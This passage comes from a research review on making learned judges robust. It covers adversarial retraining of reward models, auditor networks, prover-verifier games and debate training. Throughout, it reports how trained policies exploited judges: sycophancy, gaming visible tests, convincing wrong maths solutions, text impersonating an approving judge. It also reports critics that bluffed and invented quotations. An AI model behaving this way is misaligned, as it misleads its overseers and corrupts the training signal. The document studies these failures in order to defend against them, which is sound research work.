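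The critic also pointed out that training on human feedback already works well commercially. The reply was that it may work because the original model can already do the task, and a little training is enough to bring this out. Teaching a model something new could take far more training steps, and therefore far more labels. And on tasks too complex for people to judge, the labels no longer correct the model's mistakes, as happened when hurried evaluators approved more wrong answers after the model was trained.

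The two sides also disagreed about the harm. The critic expected a hacked reward model to produce a less useful policy, not a dangerous one. FAR.AI's side accepted that a policy that only moves from one exploit to the next is probably harmless, but worried that rewarding bad behavior even briefly could strengthen a tendency to fool the training process. One proposed precaution is to discard the policy after each exploit, correct the reward model and restart from the last good version. The number of restarts would then measure how much the judge's weakness sets back training.

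### People attacking a text classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had already tried a small version of this process with human attackers. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues trained a classifier to filter a story-writing model. The model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and the classifier had to reject any continuation in which a character was physically harmed. The team chose this task because people can easily tell when the classifier is wrong.

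They attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each:

- Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe.
- A language model paraphrased the contractors' successful passages, and the team kept paraphrases that also fooled the classifier.
- Contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements.

The attacks produced about 18,900 labeled training examples. After the classifier was trained on them, contractors with the tool needed an average of 26 minutes to find a passage that fooled it, up from 13. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 minutes to 44. The passages they still found were less blatant and more often implied an injury than described one.

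An ordinary test would not have shown the improvement. Of 2,447 injurious passages that nobody had designed to fool the classifier, it accepted 2 before adversarial training and 2 afterwards.

Retraining doubled the attackers' work but did not stop them. It also depended on contractors recognizing injuries described in the text, just as the critic's condition requires that labelers not be fooled.

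### Reward models trained against automatic attacks

Human attackers are slow, and general questions have no simple test like "was anyone hurt?" Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automated both the attack and the labeling. Their method, Adv-RM, uses disagreement between two reward models as a sign that one of them is wrong:

1. A policy trains to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores very low. Its reward is R₁ − λR₂, where R₁ and R₂ are the two scores and λ is usually greater than 1. It earns this only if R₁ is above the average for ordinary answers to the same question.
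2. The researchers keep the answers on which the two models disagree unusually strongly.
3. They pair each of these with an ordinary answer of above-average score and label the ordinary answer as better. No person reads either one.
4. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and attack it again.

The attack worked on three leading reward models. People agreed that the high-scoring answer was worse in 100% of the sampled cases for one model, 83% for another and 79% for the largest, which had 340 billion parameters. Each model had its own weakness. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the question, and another gave them to long answers with gibberish in the middle.

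The attack stopped working after two rounds of retraining. Policies trained against the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. In tests with a gold reward model, the policies' peak quality rose only slightly, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training, because each round of attack and retraining used as much computation as an ordinary run.

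This is the best evidence for the critic, since about 2,000 extra pairs made a noticeable difference. But the attack can find only answers on which two reward models disagree. Its failure after two rounds means such answers had become hard to find, and doesn't show whether both models still share errors. With much more than 1,000 adversarial pairs, the final policies got worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the attacks.

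Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested whether resistance to one kind of attack carries over to others. They studied reward models and two kinds of search-engine model, all of which score text. Three of their four attacks start from an answer that people had rejected and edit it step by step until it outscores the preferred answer. Each step tries up to 256 edits, and the attack fails if it has not succeeded within 512 steps. The fourth inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score goes up.

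The table shows results for a reward model before and after training on a mixture of attacks. Each failure counts as 512 steps in the average.

| Attack | Success before | Average steps before | Success after | Average steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to letters and words | 93% | 98 | 63% | 276 |
| Word swaps guided by the judge's gradients | 95% | 94 | 65% | 272 |
| Plausible word swaps suggested by a language model | 99% | 49 | 97% | 83 |
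| Inserted sentence | 2.3% | – | 0.03% | – |

Training made every attack harder and hardly changed the model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons. However, the plausible word swaps still succeeded 97% of the time. That attack now took up to about 21,000 scored edits instead of 12,000, a small increase for an automated search.

Reward models trained on inserted sentences also became harder to fool with changed words. But training on small shifts in the network's internal representation of words, a standard method borrowed from image classifiers, did not reliably help against inserted sentences.

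Tamber and colleagues then used the retrained reward models to train policies, which stayed closer to their starting points than policies trained against ordinary reward models. With the stronger of two KL penalties, a language-model judge preferred the answers of the policy trained against the retrained model 46% of the time and those of the other policy 40% of the time, and the rest were ties. The gain is modest, and the judge might share some of the reward models' errors. The same kind of training had left the smaller reward model in the table open to most of the editing attacks, but it still helped the policies. This supports the critic's point that a judge can be useful without being robust to everything.

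### A corrected reward model exploited again

Neither study checked whether a policy would find new exploits in place of the corrected ones. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) checked this for a model that counsels patients. Their reward model learned from about 30,000 comparisons based on the judgments of clinical psychologists. A policy trained against the reward model earned steadily higher scores from it, but the policy's results on a separate counseling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37.

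The policy had learned to begin about 60% of its replies with "Okay" and to end many with a question offering two options. In a parallel experiment on creative writing, nearly every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

A language model described 20 such habits, and the team used them to correct the counseling reward model. They paired replies that had none of the habits with replies to the same patient that had at least one, and labeled the replies without them as better. This gave about 15,000 new comparisons, half as many as in the original data. They then trained a new reward model on the old and new comparisons together, and a new policy against that model.

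The new policy's benchmark results also rose and then fell while its reward kept climbing. Most of the habits it learned differed from the first policy's. The two reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, at 78.5% and 78.6%, so that test did not reveal the problem.

The correction seems to have worked for the habits it covered but to have generalized little beyond them. FAR.AI's side feared this, but the experiment did not fully test the critic's process. It included only one round of retraining, and no psychologist labeled the new pairs. The preferred replies also had to be among those the old reward model scored highest, so the new data may have passed some of the old model's remaining errors on to the new one.

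### Penalizing exploits as they appear

Baldo and colleagues' own solution corrects the reward during training and leaves the reward model unchanged. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs along with their scores. It looks for habits that seem to raise the reward model's scores and can add a penalty for one of them to a list. A smaller language model checks every new output against the list, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5. A penalty is removed once the policy stops triggering it.

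The counseling policy averaged 3.84 on the benchmark late in training with the penalties and 3.39 without them. Creative writing scores were 60.8 with the penalties and 56.0 without. The language model that wrote the penalties also graded the counseling benchmark, which could have favored the method, but the gap was similar with a different grader. The counseling policy's score still fell slightly from a peak of 3.92, so the penalties slowed overoptimization but did not end it.

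The method responds faster than retraining because it doesn't involve training a network. But it can penalize only habits that appear several times in a small sample and that the language model identifies as faults. Repeated openings are easy to spot, but a convincing arithmetic mistake like those that fooled Zhou's judges would be much harder, since the model writing the penalties has no reference solution either.

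*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains two networks against each other while the reward model stays frozen. The *Hacker* writes answers that the reward model scores highly, and the *Auditor* uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate whether an answer's score is legitimate. The Hacker is also rewarded for evading the Auditor. When the developers later train the real policy, they multiply each reward by a power of the Auditor's estimate, so an answer with a low estimate receives almost no reward.

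Beigi and colleagues compared this with retraining. The table gives results for one 8-billion-parameter policy. In a sycophantic answer, the model abandons a correct claim when the user disagrees with it. A gaming program passes the visible tests without solving the problem.

| Training method | Sycophantic answers | Gaming programs |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34% | 4% |
| Ordinary reward model | 68% | 57% |
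| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 48% | 36% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43% | 32% |
| Ordinary reward model with Auditor | 36% | 18% |

Retraining removed more than half of the increase in sycophancy and somewhat less than half of the increase in gaming. The Auditor did better than a reward model retrained on the same Hacker's answers, so a separate detector carried more of the information in those answers into the policy's reward than retraining did. Adv-RM did worst of the three, probably because its two reward models shared the biases behind these exploits.

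Beigi and colleagues say the Auditor does better because a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can get around. But their Auditor is also frozen while the policy trains. They expect it to hold up because it has already faced a Hacker that was trying to evade it, which an ordinary policy doesn't try to do. The Auditor misclassified between 4% and 9% of answers, and a policy trained for longer might learn to exploit those errors. Its success on unfamiliar kinds of exploit varied. Auditors trained on sycophancy or on needlessly long answers recognized each other's exploits fairly well, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, but reached only 0.58 and 0.55 on programs that gamed the reward, where 0.5 is chance.

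### Prover-verifier games

A *prover-verifier game* trains a judge against attacks from the start, whereas the methods above repair it after something has gone wrong. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the game for yes-or-no questions. A powerful *prover* sends a message arguing for "yes", whether or not that is correct, and a weaker *verifier* earns a reward for answering correctly. The prover is therefore a deceiver when the correct answer is no, and otherwise shares the verifier's interest.

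They proved that the order in which the two sides commit to a strategy matters:

- If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to anything informative it sends. The prover then does best by sending messages that reveal nothing, and the verifier learns nothing from them.
- If the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, the prover responds with whatever works best against it. A verifier that can be fooled would gain by switching to a rule that cannot, because the prover would then have to send valid proofs to win. In the resulting equilibrium, every true "yes" has a convincing proof and no false one does.
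- If both commit at once, the good outcome is an equilibrium, but so is one in which the verifier ignores the prover altogether.

In one small experiment, a verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the sign's coordinates, and the verifier learned to look there. When there was no plus sign, the prover sent the coordinates of the most similar patch, and the verifier rejected it. The verifier stayed reliable even when the researchers froze it and optimized the prover's messages against it. Verifiers trained only with honest provers were easy to deceive.

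A frozen learned judge can therefore withstand a search if training has taught it a sound way to check outputs. The theorem assumes that such a method exists and that the verifier can carry it out. According to premise 2 of the original argument, this assumption fails for the tasks where developers most want a learned judge.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried the idea at OpenAI with language models and school mathematics. One large model played two provers, depending on its instructions. As the *helpful* prover, it earned reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and as the *sneaky* prover for wrong solutions that did. Training went in rounds:

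1. The verifier trained to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Its examples came from the original model and from the provers of all earlier rounds.
2. The provers trained by reinforcement learning against the new verifier, which was now frozen.
3. The round ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's correct ones. Both models then went back to their original weights, and only the collection of examples carried over.

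The verifiers were all the same size and had the same amount of training, so any gain in robustness came from better examples.

Kirchner and colleagues tested the verifiers by training new sneaky provers against them with three different reward schemes. Over five rounds, the new provers needed more and more training steps to find an exploit. After the initial round, none found one within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power. Against a verifier with a thousandth of that power, two of the three kept succeeding until round 4.

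The sneaky provers' mistakes also became subtler, going from several obvious errors to a single faulty step. Over the rounds, contractors who had 45 seconds per solution got better at judging the helpful prover's work and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The sneaky-prover test was a pilot with design flaws, however. By the end, the helpful prover was more accurate than the original model, and its solutions were as easy to check. It was less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer, but people found that model's solutions hard to follow.

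The result depended on the setup. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power made training unstable. Under another reward scheme, the number of steps needed to find an exploit fell between rounds 1 and 3, then rose from round 5. The team suspected that the two provers had developed different styles, so the verifier learned to recognize the style instead of the errors.

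Prover-verifier training needs correct answers to label the verifier's examples and to check that a sneaky solution is wrong, which it must be to earn a reward. Developers who have these answers could train the policy on correctness directly, so the method's practical use on such tasks is to make solutions easier to check. The method would be more valuable if a verifier trained on tasks with known answers stayed reliable on tasks without them, but this experiment used only school mathematics.

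### Judges that abstain

A judge that may answer "I don't know" has an easier job, because it only has to recognize strange outputs, not be right about all of them. FAR.AI's side thought this might be achievable even if full robustness is not, and saw it as the critic's best hope for tasks that people cannot judge. Oversight methods such as debate already have to allow for people who are unsure, so they could handle a judge's uncertain cases the same way.

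Ziegler and colleagues used a simple form of abstention. They treated contractors' "Unsure" labels as injuries and set the final filter to reject any continuation with a score above about 0.2%. At that threshold, the filter rejected a quarter of harmless passages in ordinary text. On the story openings they used, which often invited violence, it rejected 50–60% of proposed continuations, so the system needed two or three attempts for each one it kept. Readers noticed almost no loss of quality, preferring the filtered continuation 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

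Caution did little harm there because the story model could try again. During training, a developer has to decide what reward an output gets when the judge abstains. If an abstention counts as a rejection, the policy loses reward for unusual but good work, which let the exploit take over completely in the earlier blind-spot example. The developer can avoid this by leaving the output out of the update or sending it to a person.

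Having people label the outputs on which the judge abstains would also reduce the number of labels needed to find an exploit. If an exploit appears in one output in 10,000, people who label outputs at random will see it about once in 10,000 labels. If the judge abstains on 1% of outputs and these include the exploit, people who label only those outputs will see it about once in 100 labels.

It is hard to make a judge abstain on the right outputs. Bukharin and colleagues measured how well disagreement between two reward models predicts low quality. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.70 on answers written to exploit one of the models, but only −0.05 on ordinary answers. A judge that abstains when the models disagree would therefore catch gibberish and other odd outputs, but not mistakes in answers that look ordinary.

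Once strange outputs no longer score well, a search is left with mistakes that look ordinary. Many of the exploits in these experiments already do. The wrong solutions that fooled Zhou's and Wang's judges read like normal schoolwork, and a counseling reply that begins with "Okay" is unremarkable unless the judge is also given the other replies, most of which begin the same way.

Abstention is still useful because it confines the policy to the kind of output on which developers can measure their judge. Testing a judge on ordinary answers reveals little about how it handles heavily optimized ones, but if the judge refuses to score anything unfamiliar, the test is a better guide to how it handles the outputs that remain. Developers would still have to repeat the test as the policy changes, because optimization favors whichever familiar mistakes the judge accepts.

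### Measuring convergence

Both sides of the exchange expect a retrained judge to resist the exploits in its training data, but they disagree about how hard it will be to find a new one. A developer can measure this by running a fresh attack after each retraining and recording the effort required.

Suppose the first exploit takes 10 GPU-hours to find, and each retraining doubles the compute needed to find the next. After seven retrainings, the next exploit would take 1,280 GPU-hours, so a policy that trains for 1,000 would probably not find it, even though the judge would still have errors. If each new exploit instead kept taking 10 GPU-hours, the same policy could find about a hundred, and the developer would have to keep correcting the judge throughout training.

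The table shows what the studies found about the cost of attack.

| Study | Measure of cost | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Minutes per exploit, with tool | 13 | 26 |
| Tamber and colleagues | Average steps, plausible word swaps | 49 | 83 |
| Bukharin and colleagues | Policy training steps before quality declines | 1 (baseline) | 2–3 times as many |
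| Kirchner and colleagues | Training steps per exploit, larger verifier | Under 8,000 | None found in 8,000 |

All four measures of the effort needed to fool a judge rose, so retraining does make a judge harder to fool. But most of the figures compare only two points, and a single doubling could reflect either steady growth or a one-time gain. In the Go experiments, which ran for longer, the effort needed for the next successful attack sometimes fell after a patch.

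The choice of attack matters as much as the number of rounds. An attack may stop working because it has run out of one kind of exploit, as Adv-RM's could have, so the test should include methods that weren't used in the retraining. The test also needs a large compute budget, because an attack that fails against a verifier for 8,000 steps might succeed later, as one of the Go adversaries did after a long period of little progress.

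Developers should also track how much effort corrections take, because making attacks harder helps little if corrections become harder just as fast. Baldo and colleagues added half as many comparisons as they had started with, and a policy exploited the resulting reward model within the same 200-step training schedule. Kirchner and colleagues come closest to showing convergence, because they ran several rounds with fresh attacks and kept the verifier the same size. They could tell when an attack had succeeded because they knew the correct answer to every problem.

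## Debate training, where an opponent also argues to the judge

Retraining a judge requires a steady supply of correctly labeled errors. Debate training leaves the judge unchanged and adds a *critic*, a model that earns reward by persuading the judge to reject the policy's answer. The original proposal rested on the hope that lies would be easier to refute than to defend.

An opponent might cancel the deceiver's advantage because it searches too. When the policy finds a new way to mislead the judge, the opponent can earn more reward by exposing it, so it can correct the judge without anyone labeling the answer. The opponent can also save the judge work. A judge that overlooks 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 in a page of arithmetic may well notice the mistake if the opponent tells it to check that sum.

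The same fallible judge rewards both the policy and the critic. When the policy's answer is right, the critic gains only by deceiving the judge into rejecting that answer.

Suppose a judge accepts every answer unless a critique leads it to reject the answer. Each critique independently has a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer rejected and a 1% chance of getting a right one rejected. If the critic submits the most damaging of m critiques, the judge accepts 0.95^m of wrong answers and 0.99^m of right ones. Increasing m therefore makes the judge reject more wrong answers, but also more right ones.

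| Critiques searched | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| 40 | 67% | 13% | 54 points |
| 500 | 0.7% | nearly 0% | 0.7 points |

A policy learns to be right from the difference between how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. A moderate search by the critic makes that difference much larger, but if the search is very long, the policy loses almost every game and has little to learn from. If false objections persuade the judge as often as true ones, the critic doesn't help at any level of search.

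### Early experiments

Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained versions of Claude 2 to argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge could not read. The judge was trained at the same time, using the correct answers. On 500 new questions, its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. Stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, so most of the gain probably came from training the judge.

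In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained small debaters on a similar reading task while keeping the judge frozen. They compared the debaters with *consultants*, models that argue for an assigned answer without an opponent. Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while consultant training did not raise it.

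The debaters learned to quote almost twice as much of the story, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more. When a different judge scored the same models, its verdicts had a correlation of 0.98 with the original judge's for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had partly learned what worked on the original judge, a kind of exploitation that an opponent is supposed to discourage.

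Most of the benefit came from showing the judge arguments for both sides, and refutation seemed to contribute little. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% of the time when it read arguments from two consultants who had not seen each other's work.

In both studies the researchers told each debater which answer to defend, so they could measure whether debate helped a judge choose between two answers, but not whether training with debate improved a policy's answers.

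### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in August 2026, using competition-style mathematics problems. Training repeated four steps:

1. The *generator* wrote a solution.
2. The critic read the solution and wrote a short critique. The word limit was 50, 100 or 150, depending on the run.
3. A frozen judge read both and decided whether the final answer was right. It gave eight separate verdicts. The generator's reward was the share r in its favor, and the critic's was 1 − r, so a 6–2 split earned them 0.75 and 0.25.
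4. Training updated the one network that played both roles under different instructions.

The network was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The generator started slightly below that and soon passed it. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement. In this plan, developers would deploy only the generator's first answer, so the critique is meant to make the training reward more accurate.

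To track how well the judge was doing, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. If a is the generator's accuracy, q the share of answers the judge accepts, and T and F the shares of right and wrong answers it accepts, then

MCC = (T − F) × √( a(1 − a) / (q(1 − q)) ).

The MCC falls when either player exploits the judge. Suppose the generator is right 70% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.69. If the generator learns to get 80% of its wrong answers accepted, the MCC falls to 0.23. If the critic instead persuades the judge to accept only 30% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.27.

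| Source of the generator's reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy holds |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Without a critic, the judge's MCC declined steadily while the generator's reward kept rising. Adding a critic kept the MCC stable for much longer. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the correct answers.

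The gain in peak accuracy was only about two points. The comparison pooled three runs without a critic and four debate runs with slightly different settings, and only one run used correct answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

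In practice, it matters more that the gain lasts, because a developer without correct answers cannot tell when to stop training. But debate took more training steps to reach its peak. Only half of each batch trained the generator, and the researchers had cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two-player training stable.

The players' behavior suggests how the critic helped. When the generator was trained against the judge alone, it began adding passages written as if by the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of its answers contained such passages by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

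In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. Letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the solver has to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The generator wrote a solution that assumed letter 9 would arrive straight after letter 8, which gave 128 orders, and added several paragraphs praising the solution. The judge accepted this answer, but the correct count is 704, because letter 9 can arrive at various points in the afternoon or have been typed already.

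With a critic, the generator did not develop these impersonations, but it still took unjustified shortcuts. Some critiques worked as intended. In one, the critic explained in fewer than 100 words that the generator's claimed minimum could never occur, and the judge correctly rejected the solution.

### How far a fixed reward can be trusted

In every setup Kenton and colleagues tried, a policy trained only on the judge's verdicts learned to exploit them. They therefore hypothesized that strong optimization will exploit any fixed source of reward, and proposed debate as one safeguard developers can add against this.

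The hypothesis is broader than the experiment supports. The program that compared final answers with the correct ones was also a fixed source of reward, and training against it produced the highest accuracy. The generator might have reached some of those answers by bad reasoning, but it didn't learn to get wrong answers accepted. The hypothesis is more plausible for judges that make errors the policy can find.

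One of their side experiments suggests why a policy learns to exploit such errors. When they trained on a fifth of the problems, learning to get the judge's approval carried over to new problems better than learning mathematics did. A trick that works on the judge may work for almost any question, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some. A critic may benefit in the same way, since once it learns to counter a widespread trick, it could counter that trick wherever it appears.

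The team also instructed the generator to give wrong but convincing answers. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to nearly the same peak as before, with or without a critic. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way for the generator to win. This was a mild test, because an instruction is much easier to unlearn than a goal from earlier training.

### When the critic fools the judge

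All of these debate results depend on the word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to believe long critiques. The generator's accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think a critic that hacks the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

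The critic has an advantage because it moves second and can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the generator has to write something that will survive any attack. The researchers partly welcome this, since a generator that can win only with an overwhelmingly clear solution is under pressure to produce one. They compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. But in practice the critic often relied on bold type, capital letters and claims of a catastrophic flaw.

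This happened even though most of the critics were instructed to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training the critic often did so, but by the end it rarely conceded and behaved the same as a critic instructed to attack. Its reward was 1 − r, so it gained from every rejection, deserved or not.

The word limit also prevents an honest critic from explaining some subtle errors, which may take more than 150 words, and the judge may then miss them. At 150 words the critic was already more aggressive than at lower limits and sometimes dominated the game, although the generator remained accurate.

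*RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports that the critic came to dominate the game without the generator getting worse. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on school competition problems, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. In the longer version of the game, the generator could reply to the critique, and the critic then had the last word.

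The generator's accuracy rose throughout. With the weak judge, its final accuracy was between those reached by training without a critic and by training on correct answers. But after about 50 steps of the longer game, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it was rejecting more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed with the generator in its first turn and then attacked the solution in its last, when the generator could no longer reply. The same happened with a stronger judge, but more slowly and to a lesser degree.

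The generator's accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, the generator improves as long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, the generator still improves, even though it loses most games.

This evidence is preliminary. The published curves come from a single run of each method, and Wells and colleagues had put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the version without a critic. Kenton and colleagues add that the generator could already solve most of these easier problems, and suspect that Wells and colleagues limited it to 768 tokens per turn for this reason. Some of the rise could then reflect the generator learning to work within the limit.

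Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing critiques that the generator can show to be spurious, or having both sides submit their final statements at the same time. They don't know whether such repairs would make the game robust or just lead to subtler exploits. People who patch reward models face the same uncertainty.

### A weaker judge and an extra turn

Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than 50 words. The judge could then rarely solve a problem itself, so it had to rely on what the players wrote.

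Without a critic, the generator learned to exploit this judge very quickly. Adding a critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and adding a *rebuttal*, in which the generator answered the critique, slowed it further. With the rebuttal, accuracy was nearly the same as in ordinary debate under the stronger judge. A rebuttal didn't help the stronger judge, probably because its verdicts were already stable.

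The transcripts are less encouraging because they show that the players had not learned to argue honestly. With the weak judge, the critic invented quotations and accused the generator of misreading the problem. The generator's rebuttals used capital letters and made accusations in return. The judge still reached better verdicts with the rebuttal than without it, perhaps because an answer to each bluff made it look at the mathematics again. This result depended on the two players' bluffs partly canceling each other out.

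### When a critic is worth hearing

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied what a critic contributes before any training. In each of five pairings, a stronger model answered programming or logic problems and also criticized the answers, and a weaker model judged the answers. The critic could agree with an answer.

The judge's performance was measured with *macro-F1*. An F1 score combines the share of the judge's verdicts of one kind that are correct with the share of cases deserving that verdict that receive it. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "right" and "wrong" verdicts. The table compares debate with a version in which only the answering model argued. The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it had checked the work itself.

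| Critic and judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B, programming | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, logic | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5, logic | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B, programming | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B, programming | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

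With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points. In the three pairings where debate helped, it cut the judge's false-positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and left the rate of wrongful rejections about the same.

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate works only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treats the critique as a claim to check. In the two pairings where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarized the critique instead of testing it. With only five pairings, the researchers cannot separate the effect of these conditions from that of general ability, since the successful pairings also had the most capable models.

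A developer can test both conditions on problems with known answers before training starts, but training can change them. A critic that starts out honest may learn to bluff, and the share of verdicts the judge checks for itself may fall. *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post about the same research, raises a further concern in its discussion that a critic from the judge's own model family might miss the same errors as the judge.

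Almost all the benefit came from the first critique. Adding rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts in the successful pairings and did not measurably improve them, unlike in the training runs with a weakened judge. The two results are compatible because untrained critics seldom bluff, so a rebuttal has little to correct.

### Whether the critic has to learn

In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) replaced training with search so they could vary each player's effort separately. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. That took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500 per problem. A weaker judge scored every combination.

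If J(s, c) is the judge's score for solution s after critique c, an ideal critic picks the c that makes J smallest, and an ideal generator picks the solution that holds up best:

max over s of ( min over c of J(s, c) ).

The researchers approximated this with best-of-n. They chose the most damaging of m critiques for each solution and then the best-surviving of n solutions.

On programming problems, choosing among n solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy as n grew. Adding a critique, even one picked at random, removed this effect. Picking the most damaging of ten critiques instead made no measurable difference, nor did picking the best rebuttal. Including a rebuttal improved accuracy on programming problems and visual puzzles but reduced it on formal proofs.

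A follow-up comment distinguished two uses of extra critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while searching for the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. Averaging reduces the noise in the judge's scores and gives the critic no chance to exploit the judge's errors.

One of their examples shows how close a good critique can be to a bad one. A program used a formula for the average number of random moves needed to visit every point on a branching tree. For a center joined to two other points, the formula gives 6. One critique also calculated 6 but called the match accidental, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. Another calculated 4 and called this proof of an error, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. The correct value is 5, so the program was wrong, but so was the critique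 that convinced the judge. A search for damaging critiques would have favored that critique whether or not its calculation was right.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic did no better than no critic. The amount of optimization may explain the difference. Choosing the best of 20 solutions moves the policy only about 2 nats, while a long training run gives it thousands of chances to learn what a frozen critic fails to catch. Gould and colleagues also suspect that a learning critic may become useful only once the generator starts exploiting the fixed one. They used only 28 problems in their main analysis, and their estimates became noisier as the search grew, so they could have missed a small benefit.

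### Paying a model to fool its overseer

Most of these policies exploited the judge only when that was the easiest way to earn reward. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes a harsher test, in which the policy earned extra reward when the overseer rated its output highly but a flawless reference overseer rated it poorly.

The task came from the party game Codenames. The policy gave a one-word clue meant to lead a partner to the "good" words on the board and away from the "bad" ones, and the true score was the number of good words the partner found. A *negligent* overseer ignored two of the four bad words. A *biased* overseer considered all four but underestimated how closely two of them matched the clue. In the version with a critic, the critic named a bad word and claimed the partner would pick it before one of the intended words.

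Before training language models, the researchers ran a direct search for high-reward clues. The table gives the true scores it reached.

| Overseer's flaw | Critic | True score, ordinary reward | True score, paid to fool the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent | No | 2.16 | 1.12 |
| Negligent | Yes | 3.07 | 3.07 |
| Biased | No | 2.24 | 1.16 |
| Biased | Yes | 2.25 | 1.16 |

The critic completely protected the negligent overseer by supplying the words that overseer had ignored. It did not protect the biased overseer, which dismissed the same words even when they were pointed out. Trained language models showed a similar but weaker pattern.

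A critic can point out a flaw that the judge missed, but whether the judge then assesses it correctly depends on the judge's own understanding. The game also left out the main danger of debate training. A commenter on the study noted that the most damaging critique was always truthful, so an excellent critic could not mislead an overseer that judged similarity correctly.

### Limiting the debaters' search

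Developers can also limit how hard the players search. A newer version of the pixel experiment by Irving and colleagues tested this on images divided into 36 cells. The judge saw four cells, chosen by either a consultant or two debaters taking turns. The researchers varied the players' strength with *quantilizers*, which pick at random from the few highest-ranked moves.

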